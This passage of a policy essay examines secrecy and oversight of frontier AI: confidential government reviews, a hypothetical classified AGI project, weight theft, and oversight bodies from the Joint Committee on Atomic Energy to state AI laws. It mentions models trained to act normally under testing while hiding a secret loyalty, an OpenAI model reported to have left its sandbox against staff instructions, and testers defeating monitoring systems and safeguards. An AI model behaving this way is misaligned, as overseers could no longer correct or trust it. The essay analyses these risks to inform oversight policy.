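The tests are valuable to attackers. Testers must give a model realistic problems to measure whether it can break into a network, and publishing those problems with the results would show which attacks already work. It might also show a foreign government which company's weights were most worth stealing. The NSA conducts offensive operations, so it might not want to reveal which weaknesses it knows about.

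Confidential early access can also give defenders a head start. A bank or hospital that gets a model before criminals do can use it to find and fix holes in its own systems. The House members who wrote to Cairncross wanted more of this controlled access for trusted defenders. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defended the order as giving the government an "early look" at possible security risks.

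In August the administration could also reasonably argue that it had little to disclose. Officials were still discussing the next steps with industry, and publishing unsettled terms might have confused companies. The argument was weaker by the end of October, when the government itself listed a titled framework that was three months old, along with 28 messages about the customers it had cleared.

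The government can keep test results secret and still publish the standards it tests against. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act has publicly available criteria for classifying systems by risk. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers publish both the crash data and the standards. The comparison is imperfect, because crash data do not help anyone cause a crash, whereas the results of a hacking test might help an attacker. But it does show that standards and test results are separate documents.

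The government could probably release the definition of a covered model, the confidentiality terms, the way to apply as a trusted partner and the number of models it has reviewed. It has a stronger case for withholding specific test problems and weaknesses. The threshold is the hardest case, because a developer who knew it might train a model to score just below it. Technical secrets may be as easy to separate from the seven-page framework as they would have been from the A-12's cost reports. An independent judge who read the framework could say how much of it to release.

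### The three counts for the model review

The government's plan for a review has been public since June 2. A much smaller group has read the framework, including White House and agency officials and staff at the selected companies. Nobody has published a full list of those companies or of the models the NSA has designated.

NSA officials know the tests, the cyber director's office knows the trusted partners, and each company knows its own model much better than anyone else does. Some officials may have seen all of this, but no public record identifies them, and nobody outside the executive branch is known to have seen it all.

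The president can change or cancel the review by signing another order, and the NSA director can narrow it in practice by designating fewer models. A company can opt out. Congress can replace the arrangement by statute, with either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. CAISI's testers can only advise. A judge in the Protect Democracy case could make the government publish the review's rules but could not rewrite them.

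## A classified national AI project

In 2026 the US government reviewed private companies' AI models. Some people want or expect the government to direct the building of the most powerful AI systems itself, with security modeled on the atomic bomb program. The government has not announced such a project. If it started one, existing secrecy rules would let it keep more secret than the project's best-known advocates ask for.

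### What the proposals would keep secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one of them, *The Project*, he predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought this would not require nationalizing the companies, which might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

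Aschenbrenner wanted strict secrecy for weights and technical methods, with researchers working in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information. But he did not want to hide the project from Congress. In a footnote, he wrote that neither Congress nor the vice president had known about the Manhattan Project and that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here". In fact, Vice President Wallace did know, and so did seven congressional leaders from 1944. Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He was less consistent about foreign policy, since his model for an alliance of democracies was the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact on atomic weapons between Roosevelt and Churchill.

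He presented all this mainly as a forecast. A reply, *Against Aschenbrenner*, objects that forecasts like his help bring about what they predict, because treating AI as a national security contest makes one more likely. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national program, provides some support for this. It reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a program for years, but that the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essays.

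In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that it fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted AI, cloud and data center companies to have long-term government contracts and priority in getting supplies. The recommendation dealt with money and speed but did not specify what the program should keep secret.

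*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a fictional scenario that people often discuss alongside the proposals. In it, a company called OpenBrain restricts knowledge of one model's full abilities to the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen US officials. Chinese spies inside the company know too. A whistleblower later reveals evidence that a newer model is misaligned, and a small committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. The story has an ending for each decision.

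By late 2026 the government had taken up only parts of these ideas. In November 2025 President Trump publicly launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program whose stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery with AI, not to build AGI. His order compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. Aschenbrenner had expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, to push Washington toward a project. Models with serious hacking skills did alarm the White House in 2026, but it responded with a voluntary review, a task force and a safety pact, and left companies in charge of their models. The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not yet passed. An unacknowledged program could also exist, though the trillion-dollar version he described would be hard to hide.

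### A frontier model under waived SAP rules

Suppose the Defense Department hired a leading company to build a frontier model and made the work a waived special access program. Knowledge of it would probably spread as follows, under the rules in *Title 10—Armed Forces* and the Pentagon's usual practice:

1. The officials who approve the program know that it exists and can demand any detail. They learn what the model's instructions are only if they ask or someone volunteers them.
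2. The department notifies the six defense committees and waits 30 days. Members learn that there is a new program, perhaps under a title that does not mention AI.
3. The Secretary of Defense waives the normal reports and gives the withheld information to at most 12 committee leaders. They receive a brief description, the main milestones and the costs. A milestone might reveal an ability, such as passing a test of hacking skill, but nothing on the statute's list covers the model's instructions.
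4. The company reads in its staff. The people who run the computers may learn little about the model, testers learn what it can do, and a small group writes its instructions.
5. Other agencies begin to use the model's work, such as intelligence summaries, possibly without knowing what produced it. FBI agents had the same experience with phone numbers from Stellar Wind.
6. If the department decides to go public, it normally tells the defense committees at least 14 days in advance. Everyone else finds out from the announcement.

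The committee leaders might get less than this, since a note in the statute lists the annual reports among requirements that ended in 2021. They might also get more, because they could ask to see the instructions and threaten to cut the department's budget if it refused. But they would have to think to ask without help from their personal staff or outside experts.

The statute's reporting list suits aircraft better than AI. A legislator with an accurate description of the A-12, its schedule and its costs would have known most of what mattered about it. But an accurate description of an AI model could omit that its developers had instructed it to put one official's orders above everyone else's. Changing that instruction might take a single paragraph and would not affect the budget or the milestones.

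The president or the Secretary of Defense could cancel the project at any time. The 12 leaders could try to cut its funding, but they would need votes from colleagues who knew little about it beyond its existence.

### Why AI might narrow control further than the bomb did

Groves needed about 130,000 people, and any of them could at least have resigned, worked slowly or complained to a legislator. A national AI project might need far fewer people. Aschenbrenner expected its leaders to manage "a hundred million AGIs" doing AI research. He thought it plausible that a private chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without employees' help, because machines would already be doing most of their jobs.

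He concluded that the government should be in charge, since its courts, laws and customs have long restrained military power. His examples included generals who refuse illegal orders. But if AI can replace a company's engineers, it may also replace the analysts, officers and eventually soldiers whose refusal protects the public from its own government. Stix and colleagues, who studied companies' internal use of AI, likewise expected many of their concerns to remain if a government project absorbed those companies.

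Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organization Forethought. Two of the mechanisms they describe depend heavily on secrecy.

One risk is *exclusive access*, in which a few people control abilities nobody else can match. The leaders of an AI project could direct huge numbers of AI workers to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computer systems, while their opponents had only human staff or weaker models. Secrecy would make this worse because the opponents might not know they needed to prepare.

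The other is a *secret loyalty*, in which a model appears to serve its official purpose but covertly advances one person's interests. A developer could train the model to behave normally under testing and act on the loyalty only when the stakes were high. If the model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. The fewer people who could inspect the training, the less likely anyone would be to find the loyalty.

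Groves could influence who used the bomb, but he could not make it loyal to anyone. The people admitted to an AI project would also decide how its models responded to later orders, including orders from new presidents. The hidden instruction in Grok 3 about Musk and Trump was a small example of this control over a model's responses, although it affected only what a chatbot told its users and was soon discovered.

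The comparison with the bomb exaggerates how much control the workforce once had. Compartmentalization kept most of Groves's 130,000 workers from knowing what they were making, which removed much of their power to object long before anyone could have automated their jobs. A national AI project would therefore reduce the workforce's control most by replacing people who understand the work, such as the physicists who signed Szilard's petition. Those people are also the hardest to replace, because the project will have to admit some experts as long as AI systems make errors that only experts can catch.

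### What outsiders could still notice

A very large data center would be difficult to hide because it needs land, chips, construction workers and a great deal of electricity. Truman and Engel noticed even the wartime sites at Hanford and Oak Ridge, but neither learned from the buildings that the Army was making an atomic bomb. Similarly, outsiders who see a data center can tell that someone is training or running large models, but not what those models can do. The government could also rent computers in commercial data centers, and outsiders would then have no new building to notice.

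Commercial products would provide another clue. Customers can test each new model, which gives outsiders a rough idea of what the best developers can do. If the leading companies merged into a secret project and stopped releasing improved models, people would ask why. The project could delay those questions by continuing to sell older models or making small improvements to them.

Many experts already know enough to ask good questions about a classified AI project. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people across the AI companies had access to the most important technical secrets, although perhaps only dozens needed the details of any particular breakthrough. A classified project could limit access to future discoveries, but former employees would still know what they had learned. A worried legislator who knew enough to ask could consult one of them about what to look for.

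But their knowledge would go out of date quite quickly. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, someone who left a project two years ago would think it needs eight times as much computing power as it now does.

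Rival developers may be the strongest obstacle to exclusive access. If several companies have models of similar quality, a secret project that works with only one cannot assume it is ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan would weaken this check by merging the leading companies. He had good reasons, since a single project would waste fewer resources and could slow down for safety without being overtaken by an American competitor. But it would also leave the country with fewer independent experts who could build a comparable model and challenge the government's claims.

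Foreign spies might know more about a secret AI project than Congress does, as Soviet spies did about the bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory, a judgment that nobody outside the intelligence agencies can easily check. Aschenbrenner cited a more concrete case, the US arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. If the broader claim is right, it supports Kokotajlo's view that the Chinese government would find out about a secret project anyway.

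AI workers would not necessarily keep secrets better than people. In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of its sandbox and posted its results on a public website, against the instructions of OpenAI's staff. Replacing a project's employees with AI might remove potential whistleblowers but add a new source of accidental disclosures.

### How much difference the number of people makes

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon collapse. His original formula worked only when the number of people in the secret stayed constant, so he published a *Correction* about five weeks later. The corrected formula is:

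L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds), where φ(s) = 1 − (1 − p)^N(s)

L(t) is the probability that the secret has come out after t years. N(s) is the number of people who know it at time s, and p is the probability that each of them will expose it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. φ is the probability that at least one of them will do so in a year. If N is constant, the integral is t × φ.

Grimes's lowest estimate of p is 0.00000409, or about four in a million. For 130,000 people, φ is then about 0.41, and over three years L = 1 − exp(−3 × 0.41), or about 71 percent. For 500 people, φ is about 0.002 and L is only 0.6 percent. His highest estimate of p is 60 times larger and gives very different results:

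| People who know the secret | Chance of exposure in three years, lowest p | Chance of exposure in three years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 71% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 29% |

The model supports the general point that a smaller staff leaks less. It cannot predict how long a real AI project would stay secret, because its estimate for 500 people varies nearly fiftyfold depending on the value chosen for p.

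The data behind p are thin. Grimes used three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis; and bad forensic work at the FBI. He had to guess how many people knew about each, and he deliberately guessed high, which lowers p and the estimated chance of exposure. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, though he acknowledged that the real number was probably much lower. If only 3,000 people knew, p would be ten times higher and the chance of exposure for the group of 500 would rise from 0.6 to about 6 percent. But he could not include secrets that never came out, and including them would have lowered his estimates.

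The public did not learn about the Manhattan Project's bomb until the government announced it. The formula's 71 percent chance of exposure is misleading because most of the workers did not know the secret, and Grimes intended N, the number of people keeping it, to include only those with adequate knowledge of what was going on. Wartime censorship and patriotism probably reduced leaks too. The formula also caps φ, the rate of exposure, at one a year, so even with the highest value of p, the yearly chance that any one person leaks, 130,000 people would have a 5 percent chance of keeping the secret for three years.

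Whistleblowers also need someone who will act on what they report. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over several years before the problems became public. The staff of a classified AI project could face the same obstacle, and they would also risk prison if they went to the press.

### The case for protecting weights

The strongest argument for a classified project is that thieves could copy its most valuable product, the model's weights. A foreign government that stole the atomic bomb's designs still had to build reactors and factories, but whoever steals the weights needs only enough computers to run the model.

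Someone who stole a model could remove the safeguards that stop public models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, then pass the copy to terrorists or other states.

Theft could also give a rival most of the benefit of years of work. Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal a model that could do AI research by itself. China could then run many copies to improve its own systems, and the American lead would disappear. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, but a lead of one or two months would force both countries to take enormous risks. He was writing about future models, and said that stealing GPT-4 would not help China very much.

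In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, which defined five levels of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce. Level 1 should stop most amateurs, and level 2 most professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 is meant to stop standard operations by leading state hackers, which the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. Level 5 is meant for the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND claims only that it "could plausibly" stop most of them.

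Private companies might not reach level 5 alone. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* judges that AI companies are a long way from that standard. Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even if a private company ran a crash security program, China could probably steal AGI weights if China made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent. The government can vet employees more intrusively, threaten leakers with prison and have the NSA test a company's defenses. Data centers might need to be guarded like the most secure military bases and disconnected from outside networks.

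AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the security needed as greater than anything seen before. Such security would also slow research, including safety research. Aschenbrenner accepted some delay, arguing that the United States would be better off working at 90 percent of full speed and keeping its secrets than losing its whole advantage to theft. The 90 percent was his illustration, and the actual slowdown could be much greater. He also gave the example of trading firms, which need no government secrecy rules to protect methods that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. This counts somewhat against the need for classification, though trading firms do not usually face the full effort of a foreign intelligence service.

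Weights and research methods need different kinds of protection. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops. Methods also exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND's 2026 report lists 44 ways to steal them and makes compartmentalization the main defense. At the highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work happens at approved sites, and staff might have to live there. The report acknowledges that compartmentalization is particularly difficult for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. Los Alamos scientists complained of much the same problem under Groves's rules.

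A project that protects only its weights can let its staff discuss most of their work with one another. Trying to protect every important method from the best foreign spies as well pushes it toward the system Groves built, in which few people understand the whole project.

### Which secrets this case justifies

The risk of theft clearly justifies keeping a model's weights, the details of their protection and the most valuable methods secret. Legislators can decide whether the government should build a model without having a copy of it. They may sometimes need an expert to examine how developers trained it, because ordinary tests might not reveal a model's secret loyalty. This is a reason to give a few independent experts access to some technical secrets, but not to publish them.

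The case for keeping a model's abilities secret is mixed. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network would help attackers, but a statement that it can do the work of most AI researchers gives away much less and might matter enormously to Congress.

The best reason to hide the project's existence is to avoid provoking China. Aschenbrenner believed in 2024 that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, so they were not yet trying their hardest to steal it. Announcing an American project might change that, and it would give saboteurs a target. This argument has weakened since then. Congress's advisers have publicly called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and the president has a task force named after superintelligence. Chinese intelligence has very likely noticed. Even if secrecy gained the project a few months, the government could get the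 same benefit by keeping the location and schedule from the public while telling Congress that the project existed.

Hiding the model's instructions does very little to prevent theft, because someone who steals the weights can write new instructions. The exact wording might help an attacker trick the model while the government is using it, which is a reason to restrict the full text. The government could still disclose whose orders the model follows, which orders it must refuse and who can change those rules. If the model serves only its official purpose, publishing those rules should do little harm.

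The Pentagon could separate these secrets by making the project an acknowledged special access program, like the B-2 bomber. Strict security can also leave room for staff to report problems. RAND's 2026 framework includes protected whistleblower channels from level 2 upward, including at level 5, where employees cannot travel freely and may have to live at work.

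## Oversight by people cleared to know the secret

From 1946 to 1977, the 18 members of Congress on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to know almost everything about American atomic weapons, and they used that right to change how the armed forces guarded the weapons. The committee is the best American evidence that a program can be kept secret from the public and still answer to legislators outside it. The committee also came to promote the industry it oversaw, and it kept much of what it knew from the rest of Congress.

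### How the joint committee worked

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the program and a joint committee of Congress to oversee the commission. The House and Senate each supplied nine members, no more than five of them from the same party. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had argued that the military would trust a small committee with atomic secrets more readily than a large one, and his argument influenced the committee's size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission suggested that Congress model its oversight of the intelligence agencies on the joint committee.

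The act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Members took "currently" seriously and insisted on hearing about decisions while the commission was still making them. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and ordered every other agency to give the committee any atomic information it requested.

The committee could also understand what it received. It had about 20 staff on average, while the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could hire consultants at whatever pay it thought necessary and borrow people and facilities from government agencies.

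Every bill on atomic energy went to the joint committee, which sent the same text to both chambers. If the House and Senate passed different versions, the committee's members negotiated the compromise. From 1955 the committee wrote a yearly bill authorizing some of the commission's work, and in 1963 Congress widened that bill to cover all of the commission's work.

From 1951, the commission also had to submit any proposal to give restricted atomic data to another country to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session, which gave members time to block it. Congress later applied this kind of power, known as a legislative veto, to other decisions, including some about classifying nuclear information, but the commission often gave in before anyone used it. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional. Congress can still require an agency to give notice and wait,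 as it does with the Pentagon's new special access programs.

The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, so its legal rights alone did not make it powerful. In the mid-1950s it fought with the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who withheld some information because he thought sharing it would compromise his confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Strauss declined another term in 1958. The committee's senators approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

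### Electronic locks for weapons in Europe

By 1960 American nuclear weapons stood ready at the bases of several European allies, and the law required the United States to keep custody of them. Late that year members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected bases from Britain to Turkey with specialists from the weapons laboratories and one of the atomic energy commissioners. Representative Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, told a secret hearing that the Americans had "just a token custody" and that for practical purposes the allies held the weapons (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). One base depended on commercial telephone lines to reach the American commander in Paris.

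The members worried about spies, saboteurs and what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which rebellious officers would seize a weapon. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic lock whose master control would stay in American hands. Holifield said the laboratories started work on the idea as soon as the group got home, and the government then ordered the locks. By the time of the hearing, the administration had asked for $23.3 million to develop and produce them.

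By then the committee was trying to limit a policy it had successfully promoted. It objected to putting locks on weapons aboard American ships because a broken communications link could stop a commander from using them. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, shared this concern and told the members that their recommendations on Europe had been very helpful.

Holifield was praising his own committee, and Lemnitzer had good reason to be polite to it, but a 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. ALLIES HAVE NUCLEAR WARHEADS*, also credits congressional concern with prompting the move to tighten control of the warheads. The members had visited the bases with a physicist who understood what locks could do. If they had attended only a briefing, they might have been told that the weapons were in American custody, which was true on paper, and had no way to find out more.

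In other cases the committee used its influence to expand the atomic program. Observers have credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile admirals. It rejected budget ceilings that ruled out projects it wanted. Overseers with effective control can push a program forward as well as hold it back, and this committee more often pushed it forward.

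### A monopoly within Congress

Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. The military had also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept atomic weapons overseas. In 1971 he got himself appointed to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had access to this information.

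Symington was a senior legislator with two relevant committee posts, so most of his colleagues had even less chance of knowing. The joint committee guarded its information from them and could even classify its own material. The House and Senate usually received only one bill, and they nearly always followed the committee when its members agreed. In effect, the committee's 18 members held the control over atomic secrets that Congress had regained.

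Those people generally believed that the country needed more nuclear power. They also took part in so many of the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions that one of them, Representative Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 of "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policies each body was supposed to decide. Having helped choose policies, the committee was badly placed to criticize them. Symington was disturbed by the influence that Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had over the members.

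In the 1970s more legislators began to worry about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the jobs of regulating nuclear power and developing energy to separate agencies. The campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976. Congress abolished the committee on August 5, 1977.

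Secrecy explains only some of this, because the later critics focused largely on civilian power plants, which outsiders could study. Members could also stay on the committee indefinitely, so turnover was low. But on weapons, secrecy meant that hardly anyone in Congress had the facts to contradict the committee.

### What an overseer needs besides a briefing

The joint committee had five advantages that many of the other overseers in these cases lacked:

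- *Technical staff.* Agnew could suggest a lock, while Senator Rockefeller had no engineer or lawyer to explain the surveillance program to him.
- *Access to documents.* Lawyers found the flaws in John Yoo's surveillance opinions by comparing them with what the NSA was doing, which no summary would have let them do.
- *Freedom to consult.* The same lawyers could test their doubts on one another and argue for admitting more colleagues.
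- *A right to report.* Gary Christle's estimate of the A-12 overrun reached Defense Secretary Cheney through superiors who did not share his alarm. An overseer needs a way to tell someone with authority directly.
- *Power to delay or stop.* Without this, an overseer who has the other four can still only complain.

Two present-day institutions have some of these advantages. The congressional intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies. An inspector general works inside an agency, audits it, investigates misconduct, and reports to both its head and Congress.

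| | Joint committee | Intelligence committees | Inspectors general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | About 20 staff, plus laboratory consultants | Cleared staff, often shut out of restricted briefings | Auditors, investigators and lawyers |
| Documents | Right to atomic information from any agency | Right to request material, limited to protect sources | Right to agency records, which some agency heads can block |
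| Consulting | All 18 members, staff and consultants | Normally the whole committee, but not after restricted briefings | Own staff and other cleared inspectors |
| Reporting | To both chambers, often in secret | To their chambers, though publication usually needs executive clearance | To the agency head and Congress |
| Delay or stop | Legislation, waiting periods and vetoes | Legislation and budgets | Recommendations only |

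By law, the intelligence committees have much the same right to information as the joint committee had. Congress borrowed the phrase "fully and currently informed" from the 1946 act and interprets it as a duty to volunteer complete, timely and detailed accounts, according to the Belfer Center. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service asked whether the committees were failing to use this power or the phrase had lost its force. Exceptions in the law probably also weaken this right. A president can limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress and, even after the 2010 reforms, can keep renewing that limit.

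Senator Mike Mansfield wanted a joint committee to oversee the CIA, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a CIA memo opposing the idea, argued that control of executive agencies belongs to the executive branch and that sharing it would be "almost unworkable". The atomic energy committee shared control for decades, so the arrangement was workable, though a president determined to resist might have ended it sooner. Congress adopted neither Mansfield's proposal nor the 9/11 Commission's version. A modern copy would also face problems the original did not, including divided party control of the two chambers and many more members with strong views on the subject.

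Inspectors general have better access to records than most legislators. The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles them to see their agency's files and to subpoena documents from outsiders. The Secretary of Defense and the CIA director can block an investigation for national security reasons, but they must explain why to Congress. The bigger difficulty is learning about secret programs early enough. The CIA's inspector general heard about the interrogation program only after a detainee had died, and the NSA's learned of Stellar Wind ten months after it began. Inspectors general produced the most detailed accounts of Stellar Wind and the A-12, but only after other people had changed or canceled the programs.

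### State laws on AI used inside companies

California and New York have passed laws that cover some of the secrets AI companies keep about internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026 and found them nearly identical. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

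Both require large developers of frontier models to publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. Every three months they must also send state officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. OpenAI's pause of its long-horizon model might have appeared in such a summary. If it had, state officials would have known about the pause before the public did, but they could not have checked OpenAI's account.

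Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are shorter than the 29 days OpenAI waited to tell Australian officials about the Medicare breach, though either law would have covered the breach only if it counted as a critical safety incident.

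Only California's law protects whistleblowers, according to Kwon and Casper. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them monthly on any investigation. Like need-to-know rules, this protection depends on a person's assigned duties, so it may not cover an engineer who notices a danger by chance but whose job has nothing to do with safety.

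New York does more to identify the companies it should watch. Large developers must register with a state office every two years, but they do not have to list their internal models.

Neither law gives officials a way to verify the summaries or halt a model's internal use. Both require companies to review their risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively". Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, yet the developer may have judged each change too small to report.

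Illinois's SB 315 addresses the lack of verification with audits. An auditor can check whether a company's summary is fair by looking at the test results behind it, but without those results can do little more than the state official who receives the summary.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. That access would be closer to the joint committee's than anything in the state laws. But officials would first need to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deploying models that break its rules also applies only to models that leave the company, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for years without triggering it.

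### Promises to let evaluators in

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The companies can withdraw these promises.

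Earlier work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests what such evaluators might find. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites both examples as ways to check what companies report about themselves.

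An embedded evaluator could have four of the five things an overseer needs. With access to logs and staff, the evaluator might have learned of OpenAI's decisions to pause and resume the long-horizon model as the company made them. But the evaluator could warn outsiders only if the company had agreed in advance, and could not stop anything without the company's consent. Nuclear power plants have a stronger form of oversight. Government inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and their agency can order a plant to shut down.

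On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor who reports to directors could make sure they hear about a dangerous model. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives neither the government nor the public a right to see what the auditor finds.

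### What the two papers suggest

Kwon and Casper set out several options and their drawbacks without recommending any. Under one option, legal duties would depend on what a model does, because a company could call a model a research project while relying on it to run important systems. Regulators would ask whether the model does work the company depends on, has access to sensitive systems or runs with weaker safeguards. They could also apply the duties once the total computing power a company uses to run a model passes a threshold. A threshold would be easier to check but might miss a small, dangerous model or catch a large, harmless one.

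Other options would require companies to keep change records that an inspector could audit, or to send regulators the test data behind each summary. Possible penalties include fines tied to revenue, a ban on releasing products until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models. A ban on releases comes closest to the joint committee's power to delay, but it would work less well against a company that plans to keep its best models to itself than against one that needs to sell products.

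Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what companies should report. They include models that the public can also use, provided the company relies on them for sensitive work such as training other models. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly, with a public summary and a fuller version for regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies that will not answer every question on their list should at least explain:

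- which worrying behaviors they monitor for, and what they would do about them;
- how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public models;
- what safety measures apply to the internal models;
- what share of the changes to their training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last item is unusually informative, because a falling share would show that a company was handing control of its research to AI. The full list also includes roughly how many employees can use each internal model and how senior they are. The shorter list omits this but probably should include it, since publishing an approximate number would help a thief very little.

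The proposal's main weakness is that a company could understate its risks and nobody outside could tell. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports would leave a written record that regulators could use against them. That argument is persuasive for facts likely to come out later, such as a major breach, but less so for facts about a model used only inside the company.

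### Leaks, capture and trade secrets

Each new person admitted to a secret could leak it. The joint committee had about 38 members and staff in total. Under the formula in David Grimes's study of conspiracies, adding 38 people raises the chance of exposure by less than 1 percentage point a year, even at his highest estimate of the risk per person. Foreign spies would probably try harder to recruit an overseer than an ordinary employee, but 38 people is still a minor addition to a program that already employs thousands.

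The committee's record on leaks is hard to judge. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* describes a well-informed story in a New York newspaper the morning after a classified February 1960 session on the custody of weapons in Europe. Executive branch officials had also attended, so the leak may not have come from the committee. The members could keep a secret when they wanted to. Holifield told Lemnitzer in 1962 that they had issued no publicity about the electronic locks.

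Capture is the more serious objection, given how the joint committee ended. An embedded AI evaluator might be even more vulnerable, because the company controls the evaluator's access and could end it after a harsh report. Several overseers with different duties would help. Congress took roughly this approach in the 1970s, when it separated the regulation of nuclear power from its development and let other committees examine the subject. An AI company's evaluators could report to a state regulator and a legislative committee, neither of which depends on the company for its work. More people would know the secret, but the company would find it harder to win them all over.

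Companies also have legitimate secrets to protect. Rivals who learned that a company had suddenly shifted computing power to internal research could infer that it had made a breakthrough, and might race harder. A detailed description of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only general descriptions and send sensitive details through the secure channels that auditors already use in other industries. They say that pressure to disclose faults publicly could discourage a company from looking closely for them, and they expect confidential reviews to make developers more open to scrutiny.

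Anthropic and OpenAI have given British and American government testers non-public versions of the software that blocks harmful requests. The testers found several ways around it, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.
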